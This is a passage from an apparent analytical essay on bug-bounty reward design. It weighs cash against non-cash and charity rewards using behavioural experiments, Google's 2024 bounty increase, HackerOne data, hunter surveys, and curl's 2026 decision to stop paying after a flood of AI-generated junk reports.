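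Making hunters commit to a target would remove that fallback. Committing seems to have helped people counting zeros, but they could judge fairly well how much they could do in three minutes. A bug hunter can work hard for a week and find nothing serious because there was nothing to find. All-or-nothing rewards would add to an already high risk and might drive away people who cannot afford a month without income.

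A programme could instead ask for the choice when a hunter submits a report. Suppose it offers $300 for any confirmed flaw, or $1,000 if reviewers rate the flaw High or Critical and nothing if they don't. For a flaw that is certainly real, the $1,000 option pays more on average if the chance of a High or Critical rating is above 30%. If hunters judged this chance well, their choices would show which reports to review first, which could save triage time.

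But a hunter who puts the chance at 40% when it is really 20% will take the $1,000 option, expecting $400 on average but receiving $200. If most hunters are this optimistic, nearly everyone will choose the same option and reviewers will learn little from the choice. Reviewers and hunters will also argue more about severity, because each rating now decides whether the hunter gets paid at all. Hunters may well overrate their findings, since some of the many invalid reports that bounty platforms receive must come from people who believed they had found something.

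Advice may not correct this. In India, participants who received a recommendation before choosing from the menu walked 334 fewer steps a day than those who chose without one, though the difference could be due to chance. Woerner and colleagues suggest a trial period before people choose. A bounty programme could pay newcomers a standard reward for their first few reports, then offer the menu once they have seen how reviewers rate their work.

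By then the programme would also know something about the hunters, and it might not need a menu. Dizon-Ross and Zucker assigned one group targets based on how many steps they had walked in the first six days, and this group did as well as the people who chose their own targets. Assigning targets by age, sex and health measurements did no better than giving everyone the medium target. A menu is therefore most useful when the organiser lacks a good record of past performance. Bounty programmes lack that record for newcomers, who are also the least able to judge their own findings.

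These experiments varied the difficulty of the target and the amount of money, so they provide little evidence about how many people would choose recognition over cash. They give another reason to require the same standard of proof for cash and public credit. When the standard is the same, a skilled hunter gains nothing by posing as an unskilled one, and the choice of reward depends mainly on personal preference.

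## Experiments and bounty programmes that offer cash or something else

Three experiments that offered people a choice between cash and a gift or a donation had conflicting results. Offering a choice led to more work in a German library, made no clear overall difference among potential blood donors in Sweden, and led to less and worse work in Hong Kong.

### Cash or a thermos flask in a German library

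For *The Currency of Reciprocity*, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2011) hired 139 people to catalogue books at a German university for three hours. They paid €12 an hour and stressed that the job was a one-off, so nobody could hope to get more work by impressing the employer. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Just before they started, a research assistant told most of them that they would also get a gift worth €7, about a fifth of their pay, however much work they did.

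| Gift | Workers | Characters typed, compared with no gift | Share of books entered correctly | Correct books per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | | 81% | 68 |
| €7 in cash | 34 | +5% | 87% | 75 |
| Thermos flask | 15 | +25% | 83% | 83 |
| Thermos flask with its price shown | 15 | +21% | 87% | 88 |
| Choice of €7 or the flask | 22 | +25% | 88% | 87 |
| €7 folded into an origami shirt | 18 | +29% | 91% | 94 |

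The last column combines speed and accuracy, using the results for individual workers that Kube and colleagues published.

Of the 22 workers who had a choice, 18 took the cash. Yet the choice group as a whole typed 18% more than the workers who received cash without a choice (p = 0.038), with about the same accuracy. The difference is less certain after adjustments for factors such as age, sex and the day of the week (p = 0.08). Nearly half of the cash group had worked in 2007, three years before the choice group. The choice group typed about 15% more than the cash workers from 2010 alone.

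Sorting can hardly explain this, because most of the choice group got the same €7 as the cash group, and the result holds without the four people who took the flask. Offering a choice can therefore make people work harder even if they then pick the cash, and this experiment is better evidence of that than the letter-writing one.

Kube and colleagues, however, think the workers were responding to the trouble someone had taken to buy and wrap a flask, whether or not they wanted it, so the freedom to choose may not explain the result. They tested this idea with the origami shirt, the same €7 made from a folded banknote and a coin, which raised output by 23% over plain cash (p = 0.012) without offering any choice. If this explanation is right, adding "cash" and "T-shirt" buttons to a bounty programme's web form would do little to improve reports, and a personal letter from the engineer who fixed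 the bug might help as much as a choice of rewards. The experiment can't settle whether choice itself matters, because no group chose between two options that had taken the employer no effort to prepare.

The €7 was also a gift, which the workers received even if they typed very little. A bounty is payment for a result, so a hunter has less reason to feel grateful for it.

### Blood donors who could give the payment away

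Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, used a donation to charity instead of a flask as the non-cash option. Their published paper covers 262 students in Gothenburg, compared with 238 in the earlier account of the study. The researchers invited the students to take the health examination that Sweden requires of new blood donors, which took about half an hour including a bus ride to the hospital. They randomly assigned each student to one of three offers: no payment, 50 Swedish kronor (about $7), or a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

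| Offer | All who agreed | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43% | 52% | 29% |
| 50 kronor | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give away | 44% | 53% | 33% |

The study is known for its results among women, but the researchers had not planned to compare the sexes. Both changes among women are significant at the 5% level, while the evidence that women and men responded differently is weaker (p = 0.07 for each change). Among all participants, agreement was 11 points higher with the charity option than with plain payment. With fewer than 90 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point fall to a 26-point rise.

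Offering the choice also did no better than asking people to volunteer without pay. A charity option might therefore help a programme that has to pay because most of its contributors expect money, but it would be a poor reason to start paying if a programme already gets good reports for free.

Unlike the library workers, most people here chose the non-cash reward. Of the 39 who agreed when they had the choice, 29 gave the money away, including similar shares of men and women. People in the payment group could also have donated their money after they got home, but Mellström and Johannesson suggest that the option let people show their generosity when they agreed. This fits the theory that payment crowds out good deeds by making them look less generous. None of the people who refused the paid offer cited the money as a reason, but few people would admit to caring about how they look, even if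 they realised it.

The experiment did not measure the quality of the blood. A later study, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution covered in *Rewarding Altruism* (2011), found no decline in quality when donors received rewards. It also found that people who got a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to donate again. The library workers heard about their gift before they started, which may be why it had the opposite effect. On this evidence, a programme that sends a volunteer an unannounced T-shirt after a report could discourage them from sending another.

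### Choosing whether to share pay with a charity

Li and colleagues found much less favourable results when they offered a choice of rewards for ordinary paid work. They paid students in Hong Kong a fixed fee for 20 minutes of data entry, then invited them to enter more lines at HK$0.30 (about four US cents) per correct line. They assigned some students to a cash scheme, which paid them the whole amount, and others to a mixed scheme, which paid them HK$0.20 and gave HK$0.10 to a local charity. The rest could choose either scheme.

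| Group | Agreed to continue | Correct lines | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to cash | 70% | 49 | 3% |
| Assigned to the mix | 73% | 33 | 8% |
| All who were assigned | 72% | 40 | 6% |
| All who could choose | 53% | 28 | 22% |
| Chose cash | | 28 | 20% |
| Chose the mix | | 28 | 26% |

The last two columns cover only the students who continued. If those who left are counted as producing zero, the students with a choice produced about 15 correct lines each and the assigned students about 29.

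The mix of schemes that students chose cannot explain the gap. Of the 79 students whose choices the paper reports, 49 picked cash, the scheme under which assigned students did best. Assigning students to the two schemes in those proportions would have produced about 43 correct lines per student, while the choice group averaged 28.

The finding about quality is uncertain. The average error rate rose sharply, but a test that compares students' ranks, which limits the influence of extreme results, shows no significant difference (p = 0.14). A few very careless students may account for much of the rise. The fall in correct lines is significant in both kinds of test (p = 0.02). The largest gap, between students who chose cash and those assigned to it, is based on only 19 assigned students who continued. Students who chose the mixed scheme did not produce significantly fewer correct lines than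 those assigned to it.

Li and colleagues explain the loss with a model based on Bénabou and Tirole's. On the cash scheme, a student who puts in effort e receives

e − e²/(2c) − F + xP

The first term is the pay, and the second is the strain of working, which falls as productivity, c, rises. F is the fixed inconvenience of taking part. P is the probability an onlooker would assign to the student being altruistic, and x is how much the student cares about that. Li and colleagues told participants that their decisions were anonymous, so the onlooker may be the student's later self.

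A student assigned to the cash scheme reveals nothing about their generosity by working hard, so P stays the same and their best level of effort is c. If c is 50, for example, they would choose an effort of 50 and gain 25 − F, not counting any effect on their image.

Working hard for cash makes a student look worse if they could have shared the money, because it shows how much the charity could have had. Slacking, with an effort of 30, would give them 21 − F, which is 4 less than working hard would. But if slacking made them look unproductive instead of selfish and raised P by 0.2, it would be worthwhile for anyone with x above 20. Leaving also becomes easier to excuse, because a student who leaves turns down the selfish option too.

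This explanation is coherent, but the experiment is a weak test of it because the model allows several outcomes and Li and colleagues concentrate on one that matches their data. Students might also have disliked having to choose, although a choice between two schemes is unlikely to have overwhelmed them.

The Swedish and Hong Kong results are compatible if the effect of a charity option depends on the kind of work. People who offer to give blood already see it as a good deed, and it remains one if they donate the payment. People do data entry for money, and offering them a charitable alternative may make them uncomfortable about wanting the money. Volunteers who report bugs are more like the blood donors, and full-time hunters are more like the data-entry workers, though professionals probably feel little stigma about taking cash.

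### Why the non-cash option may look worse on a menu

The library workers preferred cash to the flask when they could choose, but those given only the flask had done more work than those given only cash. Shaffer and Arkes (2009), in *Preference reversals in evaluations of cash versus non-cash incentives*, found a similar pattern in people's opinions across six experiments. Participants who saw both rewards together (joint evaluation) chose the cash, while those who judged each reward separately (separate evaluation) rated the non-cash one higher.

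Shaffer and Arkes attribute the reversal to a change in what people think about. Someone considering a weekend away on its own imagines enjoying it. When the same person sees it next to its cash value, they notice that the cash could buy the weekend or anything else, and taking the money seems the rational choice. The reversal appeared with rewards meant for pleasure but not with practical ones. The marketing researcher Erica Mina Okada found a similar pattern in shopping, where people tend to rate a pleasurable product higher than a useful one when they see each separately, but choose the useful one when they see both together. She attributes this to people finding it harder to justify spending on fun when they can also see a sensible alternative.

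Offering a choice lets contributors compare the rewards side by side, which could remove the advantage of the non-cash one. Suppose a programme would receive 60 good reports a month if it offered only an invitation to a private hacking event, and 50 if it offered only cash. It offers both, and 90% of contributors choose cash. If each person works as hard as they would have for that reward alone, the programme will receive about 51 reports (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60). That is about nine fewer than if it had offered only the invitation, even though contributors got the reward they chose.

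The library experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Workers who could choose took the cash but typed about as much as those who received only the flask. Shaffer and Arkes measured ratings and choices, so their results don't show how hard people would have worked for either reward.

Bug hunters may also rarely judge a reward on its own. A professional who sees a programme offering a trophy knows that other programmes pay cash, and so compares the two even if neither company offers a choice of rewards. Someone who stumbles on a flaw and has never looked at another programme's rewards is more likely to judge the reward on its own.

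Because of this reversal, a non-cash reward that hardly anyone chooses from a menu might still be attractive on its own. Surveys that ask hunters to rate money alongside other benefits, as Akgul and colleagues did, may understate the appeal of non-cash rewards for the same reason. But if people rate a hacking event highly when a company shows it to them by itself, the company should not expect them to choose it over cash.

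Practical rewards such as software subscriptions are especially poor candidates, since people in Shaffer and Arkes's experiments did not prefer them to cash even when considering them on their own. Supporters of merchandise and travel as staff rewards make a similar distinction between practical rewards and treats. Choi and Presslee argue in *When do tangible rewards motivate greater effort than cash* that people treat a cash reward like salary and spend it on forgettable things such as the electricity bill, while a treat stands out.

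The usual argument for cash, that hunters can spend it on whatever they like, is weaker when the alternative is something money can't buy. In *What's a better bug-bounty reward than money?*, the software developer Terence Eden recalls winning a guided walk that was not for sale, under the Thames Barrier, London's flood defence. He suggests that bounty programmes offer rewards such as an internship or a ride in a secret prototype, but thinks cash is probably still the best reward for most people.

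### Charity options in large bounty programmes

Several large companies already let hunters choose between keeping a bounty and giving it to charity. Google has done so since 2010, when it launched its programme for web flaws and promised to match donated rewards at its discretion. In one case, Sanmay Ved bought the domain google.com through Google's own sales service and owned it for about a minute. According to Fortune's *Here's how much Google paid out to security researchers last year* (2016), Google awarded Ved $6,006.13, a number chosen to resemble the word "Google", and doubled it after he gave the money to an Indian charity.

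The table compares Google's rules as of early 2025 with those in Apple's bounty guidelines and *Terms and Conditions*, Meta's *Payout guidelines* and Microsoft's bounty FAQ.

| Company | If the hunter donates the bounty | If the hunter does not claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Doubles the donation, at its discretion | Gives it to a charity of Google's choice after 12 months |
| Apple | Doubles it for qualifying causes | May give it to charity after a year |
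| Meta | Matches every donation | Cancels it after six months |
| Microsoft | Lists no charity option | States no rule |

Microsoft's position seems to have changed. In 2019, it paid bounties through HackerOne, which let hunters donate them or split them with others. Microsoft now recommends Intigriti, another bounty platform, and lists bank transfer, PayPal and Payoneer as ways to receive the money. Hunters can still donate the cash privately, but without a matching donation.

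The match makes the donation more attractive to the hunter and more expensive for the company. A hunter owed $1,000 can keep it or send $2,000 to a charity. If they care only about how much money they and the charity receive, they will donate when a dollar for the charity is worth more to them than 50 cents for themselves. The company then pays $2,000 instead of $1,000. Early access to a model, by contrast, could cost a company less than the cash it replaces.

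A charity donation may also suit people who cannot accept a bounty themselves. A commenter on Eden's post points out that an employee who finds a flaw in a supplier's product may be unable to take cash because of anti-bribery or conflict-of-interest clauses in their contract. Such a clause might also forbid directing a donation, depending on its wording.

Hunters can read about these options before they begin, but they choose after the company has accepted the report. At Apple, they ask about donating by replying to their reward notice. Meta gives a hunter who starts the donation process 45 days to name a charity. If the hunter doesn't name one, Meta may pick one itself or cancel the payment.

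Meta's *Expanding Our Bug Bounty Program to Address Scraping* (2021) sets separate reward rules for two kinds of report about scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. Meta pays cash for reports of flaws that make scraping easier, and the finder can choose to donate the money. If someone instead reports a collection of scraped personal data they found online, they get no cash and can only direct a donation, which Meta matches. The minimum reward in both cases is $500.

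Meta rewarded reports of scraped datasets with donations instead of cash because it did not want to encourage scraping. If a scraped dataset were worth $500 in cash, a dishonest person could create one and then report it. An assigned non-cash reward works well here, because letting people choose cash would bring back that incentive. An AI company might face a similar risk if it paid for examples of harmful outputs circulating online, since people could produce and post the outputs themselves. Even with a donation, someone could still create material to get credit for reporting it.

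### How much bounty money goes to charity

Google has published both payouts and donations for several periods. Google (2012) reports that by February 2012 it had paid researchers more than $410,000 for flaws in its web services and given another $19,000 to charities they chose. For 2019, CDRinfo's *Google Paid Hackers $6.5 Million in 2019* (2020) reports total rewards of over $6.5 million and a record $500,000 in donations. Google's later yearly reviews report total rewards of $8.7 million and donations of over $300,000 for 2021, and total rewards of $12 million and donations of over $230,000 for 2022.

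It is unclear whether the donation figures include Google's match. If they do, hunters gave up only half of those amounts.

| Period | Donated share if the figure excludes the match | Donated share if it includes the match |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 to February 2012 | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 2019 | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| 2021 | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 2022 | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Hunters therefore kept more than 90% of the money in each of these periods. These are shares of money, not of hunters, so a single large donation could change them a lot. The 2019 total might also include unclaimed bounties that Google sent to charity, which would overstate how much hunters gave.

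Google paid over $17 million in bug bounties to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, which gives no figure for donations. Microsoft paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest reporting year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Apple has paid more than $35 million since 2020, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple Revamps Bug Bounty Program, Now Offers Up to $2 Million Rewards*, and Meta had paid a total of about $28 million by May 2026.

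The low share at Google contrasts with the Swedish experiment, in which about three-quarters of those who agreed gave their payment away. This is probably partly because it is easier to give away $7 earned in half an hour than a $5,000 bounty that took weeks to earn, even when the donation is matched. Many hunters also depend on the income.

How often hunters donate their bounties does not show whether the option to donate improves reports, because a donor might have found the same flaw and written the same report for cash. Comparing donors' reports with everyone else's would not help much either, since people who can afford to give away a bounty may be unusually successful hunters, and their reports could be better for that reason.

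Google also noted that the vast majority of its first reporters had never sent it a bug before it offered money. Its programme included the charity option from the start, so there was no cash-only period to compare, but cash is the likelier attraction because hunters kept nearly all the money.

A non-cash option may be useful even if few people choose it. In the library experiment, only four workers wanted the flask, but the group that could choose it still did more work than the group that received cash. A charity option could conceivably have a similar effect on hunters who never use it, by making the company seem more generous. Testing this would require comparing the reports of hunters who had the option with those of similar hunters who did not.

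## What higher cash rewards did to report quality at Google

Google has not published such a comparison for its charity option, but Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, have published one for cash. In July 2024, Google raised bounties in the programme that covers its websites and apps. Those bounties had hardly changed since 2013. The top bounty for a flaw in Google's most sensitive systems more than tripled, from $31,337 to $101,010, while bounties for its least important targets stayed about the same.

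Hunters could not choose their reward before or after Google raised its cash rewards, so the study cannot show whether offering a choice improves reports. It does show how much higher pay affected good reports and which hunters responded to it. A company considering replacing cash with other rewards needs to know both.

### Before and after July 2024

The data cover 957 confirmed bugs that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues counted duplicates once and left out bugs from grants and in-person events, which Google often aims at its best researchers. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programmes, one covering ways to abuse its services and one covering open-source software. Posted rewards in those two programmes had stayed similar since 2022.

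They asked four questions about the monthly counts:

- Was the average higher after the rise than before it?
- Did the count jump in July 2024, compared with the trend up to then?
- Did the trend become steeper? Flaws can take months to find, so a higher bounty might work slowly.
- Do two trend lines, one for each period, fit the counts better than a single line?

The test for a jump comes closest to showing that the bounties caused a change. Growing popularity of the programme could explain a rise in the average, but not a sudden jump in July. Something else that month could still have caused one.

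| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) | Higher average (p) | Jump in July (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed bugs | 35.38 | 48.33 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | 0.007 | 0.27 |
| High or Critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| High-merit reports | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) | under 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Tier 0 (most sensitive systems) | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

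None of the trends became significantly steeper. Two lines fitted the data better than one for every row except severity. Wang and colleagues found no significant change in any kind of bug in the comparison programmes.

Elasticity is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment for them. For high-merit reports, the calculation goes like this:

- Reports rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, an increase of 211%.
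- The average payment rose from $5,064 to $13,017, an increase of 157%.
- Dividing 211 by 157 gives 1.34.

Each 1% rise in the payment went with a 1.34% rise in high-merit reports. For all bugs, the average payment rose by 177% and the number of bugs by only 37%, which is a 0.21% rise in bugs for each 1% rise in payment.

The most impressive results come from very few bugs. Tier 0 bugs averaged 3.33 a month for six months, or 20 in total, compared with about six in the previous year and a half. The response was probably strong, but an interval from 2 to 32 leaves its size very uncertain. There were 28 high-merit reports after the rise, and their elasticity could be well below 1.

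The result for severity is weaker. The average payment for High and Critical bugs rose by 230%, but their number rose by only 55%, with no clear jump, and their share of all bugs hardly changed. Hunters seem to have moved to more important systems without finding much more damaging ways to attack them.

They also seem to have moved away from ordinary targets. Tier 2, which includes most of Google's normal applications, saw its share of bugs fall by about half, which implies that the number of Tier 2 bugs arriving each month fell by about a third. Google may be happy with that trade-off, since medium-value bugs also take time to triage, but a company whose ordinary products hold most of its customers' data might not be.

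### What the additional bugs cost

Multiplying the number of bugs by the average payment gives a rough monthly bill of $53,000 before the rise and $202,000 after it. If the higher bounties caused the whole increase in bugs, each additional bug cost Google about $11,500. That is nearly three times the average payment, because Google also paid the new rates for bugs it would have received anyway.

The earlier walking programme in India wasted money in the same way. The waste is smaller where people respond more strongly. Each additional high-merit report cost about $16,800, not far above the average of $13,000. A company that wants more high-merit reports therefore has some reason to raise its top bounties, as OpenAI did in 2025, but raising bounties for every kind of bug looks like poor value.

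### A few productive hunters

After Google raised its bounties, about as many researchers sent their first report each month as before, and most newcomers still never found a confirmed bug. But more newcomers found many bugs in their first six months, and more found valuable ones, and these increases were not due to one exceptional person.

Veterans, people who had reported to the programme before, also found more Tier 0 bugs and wrote more high-merit reports. Their share of all bugs was the same as in earlier periods. Wang and colleagues infer that the higher rewards led veterans to pursue more valuable targets, and that some of them could probably already find such bugs but had not thought it worth the effort.

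The newcomers are harder to explain. Higher bounties could have attracted more skilled people, made people of the same skill work harder, or drawn hunters away from other companies. Hardly any of the productive newcomers came from Google's other programmes. If most came from other companies, Google's gain was partly those companies' loss, and the same increase in bounties would achieve less if every company made it.

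This pattern fits the division between professional and incidental researchers. Someone who happens to find a flaw while using Gmail needs enough money to make writing it up worthwhile, but a bounty above that amount changes little. A professional deciding where to spend the next month has good reason to compare bounties.

The main lesson for a reward menu is that removing cash is risky. A programme that replaced its bounties with credit or merchandise could keep most of its contributors but lose the few who do much of its best work. Keeping cash on the menu avoids that risk. Incidental researchers are more likely to want a non-cash option, although their indifference to a larger bounty doesn't prove that they would respond to anything else.

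### Doubts about the Google study

In October 2024, halfway through the period studied after the July rise in rewards, Google launched a separate programme for its Cloud products. Wang and colleagues combined the two programmes because together they covered the same products as before, but publicity for the launch could have brought in bugs that had little to do with the higher rewards. Cloud products had supplied roughly 40% of the bugs before the launch. When they are excluded, 500 bugs remain and the increase in the total disappears, but Tier 0 bugs and high-merit reports still rise significantly. A large grant in December 2024 may also have held down the total by drawing top researchers away from ordinary bug hunting.

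The elasticities depend on what Google actually paid, and average payments can rise without any change in the posted rates. In the comparison programmes, which had not raised their rewards, the average payment rose 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, while the number of bugs grew by 11%. This gives an elasticity of 0.14. Average payments rise whenever hunters send a more valuable mix of bugs, so part of the change in payment is a result of better reports rather than a cause of them.

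A crude correction is to assume that the main programme would otherwise have followed the same path. Relative to that path, its bugs grew by about 23% and its average payment by about 57%, which gives an elasticity of 0.4. This is twice the published estimate but still well below 1, so the conclusion that the total number of bugs responds weakly to money still holds.

Merit marks also depend on the judgement of Google's reviewers, who presumably knew about the new bounties. Zheng and colleagues found that reviewers on HackerOne tend to give well-known researchers the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. If Google's reviewers did the same, attracting more of those researchers would by itself have added a few marks, though this effect seems very unlikely to have tripled the number.

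The most serious gap for a manager deciding whether to raise bounties is that the data contain only confirmed bugs. They can't be used to calculate how the share of reports that were confirmed changed, or how many hours of triage each valid finding took. The steady number of newcomers suggests that larger bounties did not attract many more beginners, but existing hunters may have sent more weak reports. That might have been tolerable in 2024, but AI tools have since made weak reports much easier to produce. The project behind curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, removed its cash rewards because such reports had become too great a burden.

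The improvement may not have lasted either. Tier 0 bugs and high-merit reports seemed to decline later in 2025. Hunters could have found the most accessible bugs in the first few months, but changes in Google's products, rival bounties and hunting tools could also explain the decline.

### Why a weak response does not reveal motives

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated a similar overall elasticity on HackerOne, between 0.1 and 0.2. They used more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes that paid cash between August 2014 and January 2020. HackerOne funded the work and had employed both of them.

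Their model relates the number of valid reports in a month to the logarithm of the bounty, with a coefficient of 0.68 to 0.79 in the main versions. At the higher figure, doubling the bounty adds about 0.55 reports a month (0.79 × ln 2). The median programme received four valid reports a month, which gives an elasticity of 0.17 to 0.20 (the coefficient divided by four).

Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters are "largely motivated by non-monetary factors" such as experience, reputation and altruism. That would be encouraging for a menu of non-cash rewards. But a bounty can only affect how hard people look, and what they find also depends on how many bugs are left. Two invented cases have the same elasticity:

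| | Hunters care little about money | Hunters care a lot about money |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in bounty | 10% | 10% |
| Additional time spent searching | 2% | 10% |
| Additional bugs for each 1% of additional time | 1% | 0.2% |
| Additional bugs found | 2% | 2% |
| Elasticity | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second case, hunters respond fully to the money, but most of their additional work turns up nothing new.

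Sridhar and Ng's results make the second case plausible. A programme older than three-quarters of the others received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one older than a quarter of them, a large drop when the median is four. Sridhar and Ng attribute the drop to bugs becoming harder to find. Competition has a similar effect, because when a higher bounty leads two hunters to the same flaw, the programme still learns of only one flaw.

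In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, scope was the most important factor in hunters' choice of programme (0.156), ahead of the expected reward (0.120). Most interviewees preferred a large scope because it left more places where bugs might be. Half preferred newer programmes, while a quarter preferred older ones, partly because the staff had more practice at handling reports.

Sridhar and Ng's data also offer little support for reputation as the missing motive. Hunters who wanted publicity should favor famous companies, but a company at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. HackerOne has reported that hunters become much more active once a company starts publishing the flaws they find, but that could be because published reports teach other hunters where to look.

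The estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they could not account for the severity of bugs or the scope of each programme. If a programme raises its bounties because its remaining bugs are difficult, it will have high bounties and few reports, and money will look less effective than it is. They correct statistically for slow responses to reports and the arrival of new programmes, but not separately for how companies set bounties.

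Hunters also differ in how much they respond to money, which a single elasticity doesn't show. HackerOne's staff told Sridhar and Ng that beginners cared least about the size of a bounty, because they wanted exposure, while the best hunters cared most. Google's results are consistent with this. The low average probably combines many people who hardly respond to money with a few who respond strongly, and those few matter most for quality.

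### What hunters say they want

Akgul and colleagues' scores for the benefits of bug hunting show motives more directly. Applying the earlier formula for comparing two scores gives the following results for some of those benefits.

| Benefit | Score | Chance that a hunter rates money higher |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Career opportunities | 0.091 | 68% |
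| Helping to make others secure | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise, hardware and subscriptions | 0.013 | 94% |

So hunters have strong motives besides money, but mostly not the ones that programmes try to satisfy with T-shirts and thank-you pages. Reputation can still help hunters get other things they want. Nine of the 24 people interviewed said that programmes do not take hunters seriously until they have a reputation, and five said that it brought invitations to private programmes. Credit that leads to such invitations is probably worth more to a hunter than credit alone.

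The right to publish is harder to offer as an alternative to cash. Hunters ranked reading other people's published reports third of 13 platform features for usefulness (0.137), and 18 of the 24 said they learned this way. But when choosing a programme, they gave little weight to whether it allowed publication (0.027). Much of the benefit of a published report goes to other hunters, so too few might choose to publish if they had to give up cash to do it. A programme would do better to allow publication alongside whatever reward the hunter takes.

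Surveys by the platforms let people tick as many motives as they like. In HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), 85% said they hacked to learn, 76% to make money and 65% to have fun. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), which drew on more than 2,000 responses, financial gain came first at 74%, followed by opportunities (52%) and new experiences (51%). The share naming money is nearly the same in both surveys, and Bugcrowd's list of answers has no option for learning, so the results don't show a shift from learning to money.

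The wording of such lists can strongly affect the answers. In Bugcrowd's survey, 29% said they hacked for recognition but only 5% for "clout/street cred", a less flattering term for nearly the same thing. The 85% who agreed that reporting a critical vulnerability was more important than making money from it should also be treated with caution, because few people would admit to disagreeing when the company asking hires them to find flaws.

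Answers about what people have done are somewhat more informative. In HackerOne's survey, 19% said they had failed to report a bug because there was no bounty, and 27% because the company had been unresponsive or difficult to work with. Among those who worked on vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but usually pay nothing, 79% did so to learn and 57% to build their reputation on the platform. The 57% figure suggests that people choose programmes partly by what they want from them, and that those who want a reputation will work without cash. But many of them may be beginners who will want cash once they have a reputation.

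Even an accurate ranking of hunters' motives doesn't measure how much they would give up for each reward. A hunter can value learning almost as much as money and still choose a $500 bounty over a training course, because they already learn from hunting. The same is true of enjoyment. A non-cash reward has to offer something hunters don't already get from the work, such as time with the engineers who built the system or access to a system that nobody outside the company has tested.

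## What happened when curl and GitHub cut cash rewards

Google raised its rewards in 2024, but curl and GitHub cut theirs in 2026. curl stopped paying for reports in January. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, cut cash for most contributors in May and July. Both were reacting to a large number of weak reports, many written with AI. Neither let contributors choose a reward, but curl's figures show what people sent after it stopped paying.

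### The decline of curl's bounty

curl runs inside phones, cars and televisions, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By the end it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,200 each.

About 15% of reports to curl used to describe a real vulnerability. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) put the rate for the first half of 2025 at about 5%. Around 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", worthless text plainly produced by an AI tool. Excluding them would raise the rate only to about 6% (5 out of 80), so they cannot explain the whole fall. Much of the rest was just as poor, and Stenberg often suspected that AI had written it but couldn't tell.

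Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At a confirmation rate of 5%, the team had to read 20 reports to find one vulnerability, which took 30 to 240 hours. At 15%, it would have taken 10 to 80 hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of that time.

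HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send invalid reports, but this had not worked as a deterrent, since a newcomer can open another account. Stenberg considered charging a fee, refundable for good reports, but thought it too hostile for an open project. He expected that removing the money would deter casual reporters and also some skilled professionals. He doubted it would stop the junk reports completely, because many of the people sending them seemed to believe they were helping.

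### Before and after payment stopped

Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounty's last day would be 31 January 2026. The project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which makes the first weeks hard to interpret. Fewer reports arrived, but Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026 that the change of platform may have been a cause. Some AI slop had already reached the new inbox.

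GitHub's reporting system worked poorly for curl, partly because the team could not publish invalid reports or label them as slop for later analysis. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without paying for reports.

Reports then became more frequent than ever. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving about twice as often as in 2025 and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, about the same as in 2024 or slightly better. With twice as many reports and three times the share confirmed, curl would receive about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as in 2025. The table shows this calculation for two periods of equal length, with 2025 reports set at 100.

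| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed rate | 5% | 15% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 5 | 30 |
| Other reports | 95 | 170 |

The number of reports that did not describe a vulnerability also rose, by nearly 80%, but many of these were now useful. Later in the year, Stenberg estimated in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the 2026 reports identified an ordinary bug with no security risk. That would mean 86 of the 200 reports described ordinary bugs and 84 described neither a bug nor a vulnerability. The project has said only that the share of ordinary bugs was much lower in 2025, so it is unclear whether the number of useless reports fell or just their share.

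Other counts support the sixfold estimate. The bounty's running total rose from 81 vulnerabilities in July 2025 to 87 at the end of January 2026, about one a month. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, more than seven a month. The comparison is rough because the 2026 count covers vulnerabilities from every source, including scans by AI companies.

Curl's safety did not improve in proportion to the sixfold rise in vulnerabilities found. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that every flaw found in the last few years had been of low or medium severity. In September, the project received a report of a high-severity flaw, only its third since 2021. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's own scanning tool, so whether curl offered a bounty probably made little difference.

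### Why this doesn't show that removing cash raised quality

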